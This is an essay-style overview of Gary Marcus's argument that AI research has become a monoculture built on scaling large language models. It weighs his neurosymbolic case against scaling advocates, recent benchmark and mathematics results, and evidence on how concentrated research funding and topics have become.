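# Gary Marcus on the Research Monoculture around Scaling Large Language Models

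## Marcus's argument and where it comes from

Gary Marcus is a cognitive scientist, an emeritus professor at New York University and the founder of two AI companies, one of which Uber bought in 2016. Since the 1990s he has argued that neural networks, the technology behind nearly all of today's AI, are not enough to produce full intelligence and need to be combined with older methods that use explicit rules. He also criticizes the field as a research monoculture that puts most of its money, computing power and talent into making large language models bigger and leaves too little for other approaches.

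A large language model (LLM) is a neural network, a mathematical function with a huge number of adjustable values called parameters. Developers tune the parameters on vast amounts of text until the network predicts well what comes next, and they usually train it further to follow instructions and solve problems. Scaling means improving a model with more parameters, data and computing power. The extra resources can go into initial training, later training, or the computation the model does while answering a question. It matters which of these a speaker means, because Marcus's best-known predictions concern initial training. The scaling hypothesis is the claim that scaling existing methods is enough, or nearly enough, to reach general intelligence.

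Symbolic AI is the older tradition of John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky, two founders of the field. It works with explicit symbols, rules, databases and programs, which people can read and correct. Neurosymbolic AI is any system that combines neural networks with symbolic components. For example, AlphaGo, the Go program from Google's laboratory DeepMind, used neural networks to judge positions and a much older kind of search procedure to work through possible moves. People disagree about how loosely the two can be connected. Most LLMs now run inside a harness, the ordinary software that gives a model tools, memory and control loops. Much of the disagreement over successes such as the coding agent Claude Code and the AI-written mathematical proofs of 2026 depends on whether a model plus its harness counts as neurosymbolic.

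### What a rule does that examples may not

Marcus likes to make his central point with school algebra. In *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI* (July 2025), an essay for his Substack newsletter, he uses the equation y = 3x + 2, where the variables x and y can hold any number. If x is 3, then y is 11, and if x is a million, then y is 3,000,002, whether or not anybody has tried a million before.

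Suppose a system is never given the rule and sees only pairs: 1 goes with 5, 2 with 8, and 3 with 11. It adjusts itself until its answers match. It will probably do well at 2.5. Its answer for a million depends on what it learned from the pairs, because infinitely many functions pass through the same three points.

Marcus tested this in 1997 with an even simpler rule, "give back the number you got", and he describes the experiment in *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (2018). He fed a small neural network numbers in binary, one input unit per digit, and trained it on even numbers only. It learned to copy those, and it also copied some even numbers outside its training set. But given 15 (1111 in binary), it answered 14 (1110). Every even number ends in 0 in binary, so the last output unit had been trained only to produce 0, and it did the same for 15. A person sees at once that the last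 digit should follow the same rule as the others. Adding units and layers did not help. In Marcus's terms, the network could interpolate (handle cases that fell among its training examples) but could not extrapolate beyond them.

By itself, this experiment is weak evidence about LLMs. The network was tiny, it lacked even the refinements of 2018, and a current model can write and run a short program when it needs exact arithmetic. The experiment does give Marcus a suspicion about where bigger networks will fail. In the *Communications of the ACM* interview *'Not on the Best Path'*, he told Leah Hoffmann that six Apple researchers had since found basically the same thing in modern systems, which did well near their training data and broke down far from it.

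His other evidence comes from babies. In 1999 he and his colleagues played seven-month-olds strings of syllables with a simple pattern, such as "la ta ta", for two minutes. The infants then noticed whether new strings, made of entirely different syllables, kept to the pattern. Marcus (2020), in *The Next Decade in AI*, takes this as a sign that human minds have something like variables from very early on. (Whether a machine needs what a baby has is of course a further question, and he grants that AI need not copy the brain.)

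### The argument in five steps

Marcus has spread the argument over a decade of papers, essays and interviews. In its strongest form it runs:

1. LLMs have lasting faults in reasoning, factual reliability and generalization.
2. Scaling alone will not remove those faults.
3. Hybrids of neural networks and symbols might.
4. Nearly all funding nevertheless goes to scaling.
5. So useful ideas come late or never, and the field is fragile if its one bet fails.

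Today's models can handle the kinds of examples that Marcus gives for step 1, but his argument rests on his explanation of why older models failed. For a benchmark that he presented in December 2019, he told GPT-2, an early LLM from OpenAI, that six frogs sat on a log, two left and three joined. GPT-2 gave the number of frogs as seventeen. Google's chatbot Meena named the same band as its favourite and its least favourite. Marcus argued that GPT-2 had learned how people use words, so it could predict that a number should come next, but it kept no internal model of the log that it could update as frogs came and went. If he is right, fixing one example leaves the cause in place, and similar errors will appear elsewhere. In the July 2025 essay he pointed to hallucinations, the confident false statements on which OpenAI's o3 did worse than its predecessor o1.

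Step 2 is a reply to Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI, who reported in 2020 that language models predict text better, in a regular way, as they grow. In *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022), an essay for the magazine Nautilus, Marcus made two objections. First, predicting the next word is not the same as understanding, so smooth improvement in prediction is little evidence of improvement in understanding. Second, the "scaling laws" are observations, which can stop holding, as Moore's law for computer chips arguably did. He cited early results from DeepMind and elsewhere in which models larger than GPT-3 had begun to falter on truthfulness, reasoning and common sense. A few months earlier, in the Carnegie Council's *Time for an Honest Scientific Discourse on AI & Deep Learning* (2021), he had made the point more rudely, telling his interviewer Anja Kaspersen that the OpenAI paper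 plotted only the things that scale improves.

In 2025, Marcus specified that he had attacked only the scaling of initial training. He credits later gains, from tools and from extra computing when a model is used, largely to symbolic techniques. This distinction makes step 2 narrower and easier to defend. A company could accept that step and move its spending from initial training to later training and tools, without changing course in the way he asks.

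Step 3 includes the word "might" because Marcus holds that a hybrid design is necessary but not sufficient for AI that people can rely on. In *The Next Decade in AI*, he concedes that a neural network could turn out to manipulate symbols internally without its builders knowing it, which he would count as a victory for both camps. If none of the network's working parts corresponded to symbol manipulation, he says, the symbolic camp would have lost. His view could therefore be proved wrong, but testing it requires somebody to work out what goes on inside a successful network, and that work is far from finished for the largest ones.

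Steps 4 and 5 are about money and people, and need a different kind of evidence. Step 5 describes crowding out, the loss of work on alternatives that researchers would have done if the resources had not gone to the dominant method. Someone could accept the whole technical case and still deny this loss because they think hybrids are simply hard to build. The two steps still depend on the technical case in one respect, because if scaling alone were enough, putting nearly all the money into it would make sense and most of the complaint would go away.

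"Fragile", in step 5, covers three worries. One is that the science could reach a dead end. Marcus compares the field to someone coming down a mountain who only takes nearby steps that lead lower. The walker can end up in a high valley, where every direction is uphill and the bottom is still far off. Researchers who always pursue the next small improvement on a benchmark may likewise never reach a better method that would do worse at first.

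Marcus's economic worry is that companies and investors have relied on the assumption that scaling will pay. He wrote in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* that tens of billions of dollars could go to waste if scaling failed to produce safe self-driving cars. By late 2025, he was warning in *"Scale Is All You Need" Is Dead* of damage to the whole American economy.

The safety concern is that society will come to depend on systems that nobody can inspect or reliably constrain, with no better-understood alternative available. Marcus wants to keep symbolic components partly because they are well suited to formal verification, the mathematical checking that chip designers use. A related danger, deployment monoculture, arises when many users and institutions rely on the same or very similar models, so that one flaw affects all of them at once. This can happen even when research is varied.

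One of these worries could prove right and another wrong. LLMs could work well and still earn too little to repay their investors, which would be an economic failure but not a scientific one. The safety worry does not require the bet to fail, and it gets worse if LLMs succeed well enough for everybody to depend on them while the faults in step 1 remain.

### How the complaint about money joined the technical one

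Marcus was already unhappy with how institutions funded AI before LLMs mattered to anyone outside the field. In *Artificial Intelligence Is Stuck. Here's How to Move It Forward*, a July 2017 op-ed for The New York Times, he envied the size of research projects in physics and feared that neither small university laboratories nor larger industry ones were up to the problem. He was complaining about the scale of the effort and had not yet objected that everyone was taking the same approach.

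*Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* followed in January 2018 and is nearly all technical. Marcus listed ten weaknesses in deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers, including its need for large amounts of data, its opacity and its trouble with cause and effect. He cited other people's experiments. One team found that a system that had mastered the video game Breakout failed when they changed the height of the paddle. Robin Jia and Percy Liang added an irrelevant sentence to passages in a reading test, and the average accuracy of sixteen models fell from 75 to 36 percent. Near the end, Marcus named his "largest fear", that the field would dwell on accessible but limited models and neglect riskier ideas. This is an early form of the monoculture argument, though it concerns attention more than funding. He also warned that overselling could cause another "AI winter", a collapse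 of interest and money like that of the 1970s.

*Rebooting AI* (2019), which Marcus wrote with the New York University computer scientist Ernest Davis, also makes a technical argument. It criticizes deep learning in general; GPT-2 came out after the book had gone to press. In a passage Marcus quotes, the book proposes first building systems that can represent time, space, causality, physical objects and people, then adding powerful reasoning, and finally a way of learning that builds on all this. Marcus told the Carnegie Council that the whole point of the book was that existing technology was not on course to become trustworthy.

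In *The Next Decade in AI* (February 2020), Marcus wrote that far fewer resources had gone into hybrids than into "pure" deep learning, but he gave no figures. He also described a private letter from a young researcher at a prominent deep learning laboratory who had wanted to write about symbolic AI for two years, but held back each time for fear of the effect on their career. One anonymous letter shows that the fear existed, but not how common it was.

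In *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022), Marcus made the claim more strongly, writing that "almost all research investments" had moved toward deep learning. He borrowed the linguist Emily Bender's remark that overblown promises about models like GPT-3 suck the oxygen out of the room for other research. But later in the article he reported that large contingents at IBM, Intel, Google, Facebook and Microsoft had started to invest seriously in neurosymbolic work. Both statements can be true, but without numbers a reader cannot tell how much investment went to other approaches.

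In his book *Taming Silicon Valley* (2024), Marcus argues that AI is not on the right path "either technically or morally". He compares LLMs to what the psychologist Daniel Kahneman called System One, fast and automatic thought, and classical AI to the slower, deliberate System Two. In a conversation with Hoffmann about these ideas, he said that venture capitalists want to invest only in LLMs and that "there's no oxygen left for anything else."

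The July 2025 essay on o3 and Grok 4 joins all five steps. Marcus pointed out that OpenAI had been letting its models call a Python interpreter, a purely symbolic program, since 2023. When Elon Musk's company xAI launched Grok 4, its chart for a hard test called Humanity's Last Exam showed returns from training flattening out and a large jump once the model could use tools. Marcus took this as vindication. He also wrote that nearly all funding had gone into making LLMs larger, and that important ideas probably remained undiscovered as a result.

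These two halves are in some tension, because if the leading laboratories had been building hybrids for two years, the monoculture was less complete than Marcus claims in the essay. His reply, so far as he gives one, is that adding an interpreter to an LLM falls well short of the integration he wants, and that company secrecy keeps the public science of hybrids poor.

Marcus's newest academic statement is *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic* (Belle and Marcus, 2026), a paper for the annual conference of the AI association AAAI. It traces the history of hybrid systems and argues against "scaling is all you need". The abstract recommends neurosymbolic methods for applications that need structured knowledge, explanations and trust but, unlike his earlier statements, makes no claim about funding.

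### Hao's account and Marcus's word for it

In the July 2025 essay, Marcus quotes at length from the journalist Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI*. He introduces the key passage by saying that Hao shows the field has become "an intellectual monoculture", with the neurosymbolic approach largely abandoned. The passage itself does not contain the word "monoculture". In it, Hao writes that funding has accelerated "almost exclusively in the pure connectionist direction", meaning toward neural networks. She says that whether Marcus is right about neurosymbolic AI is "beside the point". She is troubled by the "whittling down and weakening of a scientific environment" in which researchers could have explored that possibility and others.

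So Hao supports steps 4 and 5 and takes no position on step 3. Her version is stronger in one way, because it would hold even if Marcus's favoured alternative turned out not to work. It is also broader, because she describes a concentration on neural networks of every kind, whereas Marcus usually means LLMs, and sometimes only the scaling of their initial training. The broader reading covers a lot of varied research, including neural networks unrelated to language. Evidence for one reading may therefore not support another.

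### Why Marcus thinks the field narrowed

Marcus lays much of the blame on Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer who shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun. Marcus says the trouble began as a feud. Minsky and Seymour Papert published a mathematical critique of simple neural networks in 1969, enthusiasm cooled for over a decade, and the people who still believed in the networks came back with a grudge. Hinton at first tried to reconcile the two traditions, and in 1990 he published a special issue of the journal Artificial Intelligence for that purpose.

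By 2015 he had turned against symbols altogether. At a workshop at Stanford he compared them to the luminiferous aether, the substance that physicists once wrongly supposed light needed in order to travel. The same year Hinton, LeCun and Bengio published an article on deep learning in Nature that ended with an attack on symbols; in Noema's *Deep Learning Alone Isn't Getting Us To Human-Like AI*, Marcus says that they hoped to banish symbol manipulation entirely. Later Hinton told an audience of politicians that further investment in symbolic methods would be "a huge mistake", and likened hybrids to putting electricity into a petrol engine when one could build an electric car. (Marcus's texts disagree about who was listening: European Union leaders, the European Parliament or the G7.)

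Marcus complains that Hinton has never published a detailed argument for any of this. But one remark he quotes does contain a short argument, that all recent progress had come from "sucking in data, not from people putting programs inside." That track record was a respectable reason to prefer neural networks. A reader who had worked with Doug Lenat, the builder of the giant symbolic knowledge base Cyc, made this point in the comments on Marcus's newsletter, saying that symbolic AI had half a century of hype and spending behind it and had not delivered. Marcus half agrees. He calls the results of Cyc's thousands of person-years "not compelling", and says much the same of early hybrids. Hinton was also not alone. Scientific American quotes Richard Sutton, another Turing Award winner, as saying that adding a hand-crafted symbolic element is "probably a mistake". Marcus writes that Hinton's hostility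 "probably delayed" tools such as the code interpreter by years, but he is guessing at what would have happened without one man's influence, and he offers no way to check the guess.

Marcus also suggests a financial reason why the industry rallied round a single approach. He says nobody knows for sure, but it "may well be as simple as money." If scaling leads to general intelligence, the main ingredient is capital, which investors can supply. They have much less to invest in if progress depends on a scientific idea that nobody has found yet. This seems to explain the years after GPT-3, when the sums became very large, better than the feud does. Hinton's speeches of 2015 and 2018 came earlier, and could at most explain the mood among researchers before the money arrived.

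### What he wants instead

Marcus's consistent position is that neural networks should do the learning and pattern recognition, and that something with explicit variables should do the abstract reasoning. In 2018 he wrote that deep learning should stay as one tool among many, like a power screwdriver in a workshop that also needs hammers and pliers. In 2025 he thought it sensible to include LLMs somewhere in the next generation of AI, though perhaps a mistake to leave them at the core. People often take him to be calling for the end of neural networks, though he has said otherwise many times. The publicity for *Could an Alternative AI Save Us From a Bubble?*, a podcast with him from the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, describes him as believing that we need to "ditch LLMs and go back to the drawing board." He is partly responsible for the confusion, because he told the Carnegie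 Council in 2021 that he hoped we would not use GPT at all, and that we needed "some other system entirely".

*The Next Decade in AI* turns this into a four-part research programme. Researchers would first develop hybrid architectures, then build large stores of knowledge, including the causal and commonsense knowledge that Cyc's builders tried to write down by hand. Next, they would work on tools for reasoning over that knowledge. Finally, they would look for ways to let a system build and revise a model of a particular situation, as a reader of *Romeo and Juliet* does after learning that Romeo has killed himself over a misunderstanding.

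Marcus's model for funding such a programme is CERN, the European physics laboratory, where thousands of scientists pursue tightly defined goals with billions in public money and share the results. His 2017 op-ed proposed an international AI mission to teach machines to read, as a public good. For comparison, he mentioned the largest "open" effort of the day, OpenAI, which had about fifty staff. In the Carnegie Council interview he narrowed the mission to language understanding for medicine. The system would read a report of an experiment, see whether it had a control group, and combine its findings with those of other studies. This would need a large knowledge base that nobody wants to build alone. He said the work was too big for a university laboratory or a start-up, and not central enough to the business of a company like Google.

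A single giant institute with a single mission makes sense as a second large bet alongside the one industry is already making, though it may seem an odd remedy for a monoculture. It would widen the field only to the extent that its directors resisted adopting whatever method was winning elsewhere.

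## The case for scaling, and the dispute over what recent successes show

Defenders of the field's concentration on scaling argue from history that researchers who bet against more computing have kept losing. Richard Sutton set out this argument in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), a two-page essay that advocates of ever-larger neural networks have quoted ever since. According to Sutton, AI researchers like to build their own understanding of a problem into their programs. This is satisfying and works for a while, but then progress levels off, computing becomes much cheaper, and a general method that can use the extra computing overtakes the hand-built one.

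His first example is chess. In 1997 Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by searching through enormous numbers of positions, to the dismay of researchers who had been trying to program an understanding of the game. Search succeeded in Go twenty years later, once programs combined it with learning from games against themselves. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs built on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract, and neural networks have since continued the trend with even less built-in knowledge.

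If the pattern holds, the field is right to concentrate on whatever uses computing best. Sutton also sees crowding out, but in the opposite direction from Marcus. "Time spent on one is time not spent on the other," he writes, so the years researchers spend writing down human knowledge are taken from work on the methods he expects to win.

However, people often read Sutton's lesson too broadly. He names two methods that scale, learning and search, and Deep Blue's search was thoroughly symbolic, with explicit positions and rules. His history is evidence against hand-built knowledge of the kind in Cyc, but much weaker evidence against symbols in general. Stockfish, now the strongest chess program, is a hybrid that uses a neural network alongside an explicit tree of legal moves, as Scientific American pointed out in the article where Sutton advised against hybrids.

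Sutton's views also give only partial support to companies that build LLMs. He rejects Marcus's remedy but shares his doubt that LLMs are enough. In Dwarkesh Patel's podcast interview *Richard Sutton* (September 2025), he agreed that LLMs use massive computation, but added that they are also a way of putting in lots of human knowledge, because they learn from what people have written. He expects them to be overtaken by systems that learn from their own experience, by trying things and seeing what happens, which would be another instance of the bitter lesson. More recently, in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he put LLMs at roughly a quarter of intelligence.

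### What a tenfold increase buys

The 2020 scaling law of Jared Kaplan and colleagues gave the scaling side its numbers. It concerns a model's loss, which is its average error in predicting the next piece of text. When neither data nor training time holds the model back, the curve of loss against size is roughly

L(N) = (N_c / N)^0.076

where L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and N_c is a constant. Making N ten times larger multiplies the loss by 10^−0.076, or about 0.84, so the error falls by 16 percent. A model with a loss of 3.0 would drop to about 2.5, and another tenfold increase would bring it to about 2.1. These numbers are easier to picture as perplexity, which is roughly how many equally likely continuations the model is choosing among. It would fall from 20 to 12 and then to 8. For computing power the exponent was about 0.05, so ten times the computing cut the error by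 about 11 percent.

Later researchers revised the exponents, but the general approach has lasted. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss can still forecast how strong a model will be after its initial training.

Supporters of scaling emphasize that loss kept falling along the curve. Buying more computing became a fairly predictable investment, which was new in AI, and modest drops in loss came with abilities that nobody had planned, such as GPT-3's three-digit arithmetic. Marcus can use the same curve to argue that improvement requires too much scale, since the formula implies that halving the error takes about 9,000 times as many parameters. The formula cannot settle his other objection, that prediction is not understanding, because it has no term for truthfulness or reasoning.

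Scott Alexander took up that objection in 2022 on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. Marcus had published lists of questions that GPT-2 got wrong, and GPT-3, about a hundred times larger, got many of them right. Marcus replied that the underlying problem, the lack of an internal model of the world, remained, and that he and Ernest Davis could easily find new failures. Alexander agreed that they could but denied that this was evidence of a ceiling. He asked why improvement should stop short of human level if each model does better than the last and Marcus cannot name a kind of reasoning problem that will defeat all the later ones.

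Alexander also gave Marcus's questions to a five-year-old, who scored 73 percent to GPT-3's 63. One child is a small sample, but her mistakes illustrate his point that children can get such questions wrong without lacking a special faculty for modelling the world. He suspects that this faculty grows out of a lot of simpler pattern-matching. He put the odds of this close to 50-50, so he was claiming only that Marcus had ruled it out too early.

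The journalist Garrison Lovely makes a different reply in *Why Deep Learning Hasn't Hit a Wall* (2026). He counts at least three occasions when writers announced that AI had hit a wall: Marcus's 2022 essay, reports of diminishing returns in late 2024, and the disappointing release of GPT-5. He thinks they saw one method level off and wrongly concluded that the whole field had. In his account, each method improves slowly, then quickly, then hardly at all, and by then researchers have moved to another, so overall progress stays steady. The late-2024 reports, for example, came at about the same time as the first reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer.

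Lovely's argument is a good defence of AI progress but a weaker defence of the scaling hypothesis. He accepts that each method eventually stops producing gains, which is much of what Marcus says about initial training. His argument also depends on a supply of new methods, which Marcus fears the monoculture will cut off.

### Has scaling stalled?

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, publishes the best-known measure of overall progress. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) defined a model's time horizon as the time skilled humans need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. In March 2025 the best models had a time horizon of about 50 minutes, which had been doubling every seven months. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported that by November 2026 public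 models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on a harder set of tasks, with a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that its tasks are self-contained and well specified, so the right comparison is a new hire or a freelancer with no background on the project. Progress on this measure has not stalled, but a 27-hour horizon does not mean that a model can take over 27 hours of any employee's work.

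The time horizon, however, measures a whole system, so it cannot separate the effect of size from that of better training or a better harness. The research group Epoch AI found that capabilities improved faster when developers began to use more reinforcement learning (later training that rewards a model for results, such as a correct answer or working code) and more computing power when running the model. One of Epoch's four measures, a test that gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, showed no speedup. Marcus could take this as a sign that tools caused the speedup on the other measures, but Epoch suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on the conditions in this test.

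Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 had about the same loss after initial training, yet scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training. So for a while OpenAI made large gains with little help from the kind of scaling that Marcus attacked. But reinforcement learning trains the same neural network and uses a great deal of computing, so it is hard to see as a turn toward symbolic methods.

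Progress in initial training then sped up again. In November 2026 OpenAI published the loss of 13 of its models on text from its own codebase. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated for METR that this loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. Standard scaling laws would have suggested a slowdown. The acceleration challenges the view that initial training had little room left for improvement.

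The recent successes probably came from both size and new ideas. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), gw, a commenter on the forum LessWrong, suggests a mundane explanation in which OpenAI had failed to scale up initial training for two years, then fixed the problem, applied two years of accumulated research all at once, and caught up on size. If so, the earlier pause was one company's problem and is weak evidence about whether scaling works.

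Much of the progress in initial training has come from better data and model designs rather than from larger models or symbolic methods. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using different combinations of the public methods and data of each year from 2019 to 2025. They found that better data had made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs had made it 3.7 times as efficient. Their models were far smaller than commercial ones, so the proportions may differ for frontier models.

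The new OpenAI figures support Marcus on one point: he has warned since 2022 against treating progress in prediction as progress in what models can do. The loss broke sharply from its trend, but two broad indices of capability did not, so seven times faster progress in prediction has not yet brought seven times faster progress in capability. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports a tentative explanation from METR's researchers, that models differ in how well they use additional output.

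The year's mathematical results are the most striking evidence against a stall. Kakaes reported in *Transformation*, his Quanta Magazine column, that OpenAI had resolved one of the Millennium Prize problems by setting 10,000 AI agents to work on the Navier–Stokes equations for the motion of fluids. In October the company released 372 further results. In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers.

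These results measure the ability to find proofs, a task where a checker can tell right from wrong. They also do not isolate the effect of model size. The Navier–Stokes result used a huge amount of computing when the model was run. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the October results took an average of about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing each, which rules out 10,000 agents per problem. Those gains must have come mostly from how OpenAI built and trained the model, and the company has published little about that.

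### Who gets the credit

Marcus accepts many of these successes and argues that they support his position. *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM* discusses the leaked source code of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Marcus found at its centre a 3,167-line file that is largely one big conditional, with 486 branch points and twelve levels of nesting. He writes that John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky would have recognized it at once. He concludes that Claude Code "isn't better because of scaling. It's better because it is neurosymbolic."

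The file shows that Anthropic's engineers wanted some steps to happen the same way every time, but not that it made the product better. Companies have wrapped LLMs in ordinary software, which is full of conditionals, from early on. A sympathetic reader of the essay recalled in a comment that GPT-3 already came with a string-matching filter. If both the old and new systems were neurosymbolic, being neurosymbolic cannot explain the difference between them.

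By contrast, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), writes in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that the many methods in modern AI are mostly "harnessing" an intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large amount of data. On this view, an LLM that calls a program is like a person who picks up a calculator. The LLM controls when the program runs, what input it receives and how its answer is used, so adding such tools continues the existing line of LLM research.

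Marcus's definition has arguably also widened. In 2021 he wanted to replace GPT altogether. He now says an LLM inside a symbolic loop is "exactly where I have said for 25 years" the field needed to go. In his defence, he described hybrids in 2020 as only the first of four steps, and he says the other three are still to come. He has also told Scientific American that neurosymbolic AI is "a very large universe". But the more systems the term covers, the less the success of any one of them supports his position.

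The Grok 4 chart that Marcus cites has the same limitation. It compares the model's scores with and without tools, and the tools clearly help. To learn how much of the final score comes from the tools, one would also have to give them to a much weaker model.

ARC-AGI-3 comes closer to such a comparison. The test puts a system into unfamiliar game-like environments whose rules it has to work out for itself. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every environment, while the leading models scored under 1 percent. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 percent with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3 percent with the standard one, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

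The adapted setup raised the same model's score by about 30 points. This large gain supports Marcus's general view that what surrounds a model matters. On the standard setup, though, the leading score rose by about 70 points in eight months, and most of that rise is hard to attribute to the harness. The rise reflects the combined effect of size, data and later training, so it doesn't measure scale alone. An adapted setup also need not contain any symbolic reasoning, since it may only change how the model receives the game and keeps track of its earlier moves.

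In mathematics, the symbolic component is Lean, a program that checks every logical step of a proof written in its formal language. Marcus first responded to the October results by saying that nobody outside OpenAI could tell what Lean had contributed. In *Complementary remarks from Gary Marcus and Terence Tao* (2026), he asked whether the model had written each proof in full before Lean checked it, or had repeatedly revised it using Lean's feedback. He wrote that the system might be a real step toward general intelligence, or only a clever use of Lean and synthetic data in a field where answers can be checked.

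This complaint was fair, and much of it still applies. OpenAI released the prompts for only ten of the results. But Marcus overstated the problem when he wrote that nothing was known about the failure rate. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reported that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so the model produced results on roughly 9 percent.

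According to Leech and colleagues, 42 percent of the October results came with a complete Lean certificate, so most did not depend on one. The certificates certainly add reliability. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, notes that nobody has had to retract an AI result with a Lean certificate, while several without one have been withdrawn. Lean may also have helped a great deal during training, by identifying which of the model's attempts were right. If so, Marcus's claim to part of the credit would be much stronger, but outsiders cannot know unless OpenAI discloses its methods.

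His response to the Riemann proof emphasized the human role more. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!* (2026), he called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" and stressed that Alpöge had guided Claude for months. As far as he could tell, current AI could not have done it alone. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, cites Quanta's similar description of months of repeated work under expert guidance.

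But OpenAI said that most of the October results came from a single prompt to a single agent, Dent (2026) reported in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. Alpöge had also said in August that the public model Claude Fable reproduced about half of ten earlier OpenAI results within a day, from a generic prompt and without internet access, according to eWeek's *OpenAI's New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances*. So although human guidance was essential to the Riemann proof, it cannot be the general explanation for AI's mathematical results in 2026.

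Marcus's better evidence is mathlib, the library of formal mathematics that Alpöge and Claude relied on. Hundreds or perhaps thousands of people wrote its more than two million lines over several years, largely by hand. This store of explicit knowledge, with a symbolic program to check what follows from it, looks far more like Marcus's 2020 research programme than Claude Code's conditionals do. It is also an awkward case for Sutton, who would not expect hand-built knowledge to matter so much. Yet Marcus uses mathlib mainly to argue that Alpöge and Claude's result will not carry over to biology, business or robotics, where nothing like it exists.

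He compares the proof to Deep Blue's victory, an amazing use of brute force that "didn't generalize to all that much else". In 2019, Sutton attributed the same complaint to chess researchers disappointed by Deep Blue's win in 1997. They were right that Deep Blue could only play chess, but search, the method they thought was a dead end, later helped win at Go.

### Marcus's forecasts so far

Marcus was most clearly wrong when he suggested in 2022 that models larger than GPT-3 were already faltering on reasoning and common sense. Later models got much better at both. The 2026 loss figures also count against any expectation that gains from initial training were nearly exhausted, although data and new ideas probably contributed to those figures along with size.

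Marcus's 2024 prediction that methods relying on verification would help mathematics more than other fields has also held up well. In METR's latest tests, models did best on tasks with checkable answers. When asked to design new AI evaluations, they produced none that METR's staff found useful, and they graded philosophical arguments less well than humans did, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Sutton had similarly told Patel that a mathematical problem is closer to ordinary planning, whereas a system has to learn about the physical world from experience. The gap may shrink as developers find ways to reward work that is harder to check.

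In 2022 Marcus also offered to bet that he and Davis would find plenty of failures in GPT-4 within a day of getting access. Alexander declined because he expected to lose, so the offer is weak evidence about who was right.

The largest forecast, that general intelligence will need a neurosymbolic design, is undecided and may remain so for longer than it should. Alexander gave a 66 percent chance that the first generally intelligent system will descend from GPT-3's kind of deep learning without a further shift centred on the neurosymbolic additions Marcus has in mind. To settle this, people will first have to agree on whether 3,167 lines of if-then rules around an LLM count as such a shift.

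## Whether the concentration on LLMs has crowded out alternatives

Marcus's complaint about resources combines three claims: that most money, computing power and talent go to LLMs, that other approaches get less than they would have without the LLM boom, and that the field has lost something valuable as a result. Researchers can test the first claim by counting papers, dollars or chips. The second is harder to establish because it requires a comparison with a world without the boom, which nobody can observe. The third also requires knowing what researchers would have found if they had worked on other approaches. Someone could therefore agree with Marcus that LLMs get most of the resources and still doubt that the field has missed much.

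### How concentrated research is

One of the most detailed measurements predates ChatGPT. In *A narrowing of AI research?*, Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2020) picked out the AI papers from 1.84 million on the preprint archive arXiv and sorted them into topics by which words tend to occur together. They then measured diversity in three ways. A "balance" measure depends on how evenly the papers spread over the topics. The Weitzman measure depends on how much the topics differ from one another, however few papers each one has, and the Rao-Stirling measure combines the two. If 97 papers out of 100 dealt with neural networks and the other three with very different subjects, the field would look narrow on balance but could still look diverse on the Weitzman measure.

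As measured by balance and the Rao-Stirling index, AI research became much more diverse after 2012, as deep learning took off, and its diversity then stagnated from 2017. Topics in the archive's general AI category, which leans toward symbolic methods, lost share. But 60 percent of all the AI papers appeared after 2018, so the number of papers on those topics may not have fallen.

Klinger and his colleagues also found that research involving companies was narrower than other research on every measure. However, some of the institutions with the narrowest research relative to their output were famous universities, including MIT, Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and Berkeley. These estimates are imprecise, but they suggest that giving more money to leading universities would not automatically produce more variety.

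*Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) counted 80,814 papers accepted by five leading conferences between 2017 and 2025. Until 2022, fewer than 340 papers a year had a keyword containing "language model". The number was 944 in 2023 and 3,720 in 2025, about 19 percent of that year's 19,800 papers. Papers without such a keyword also increased over the same three years, from about 8,400 to about 16,100.

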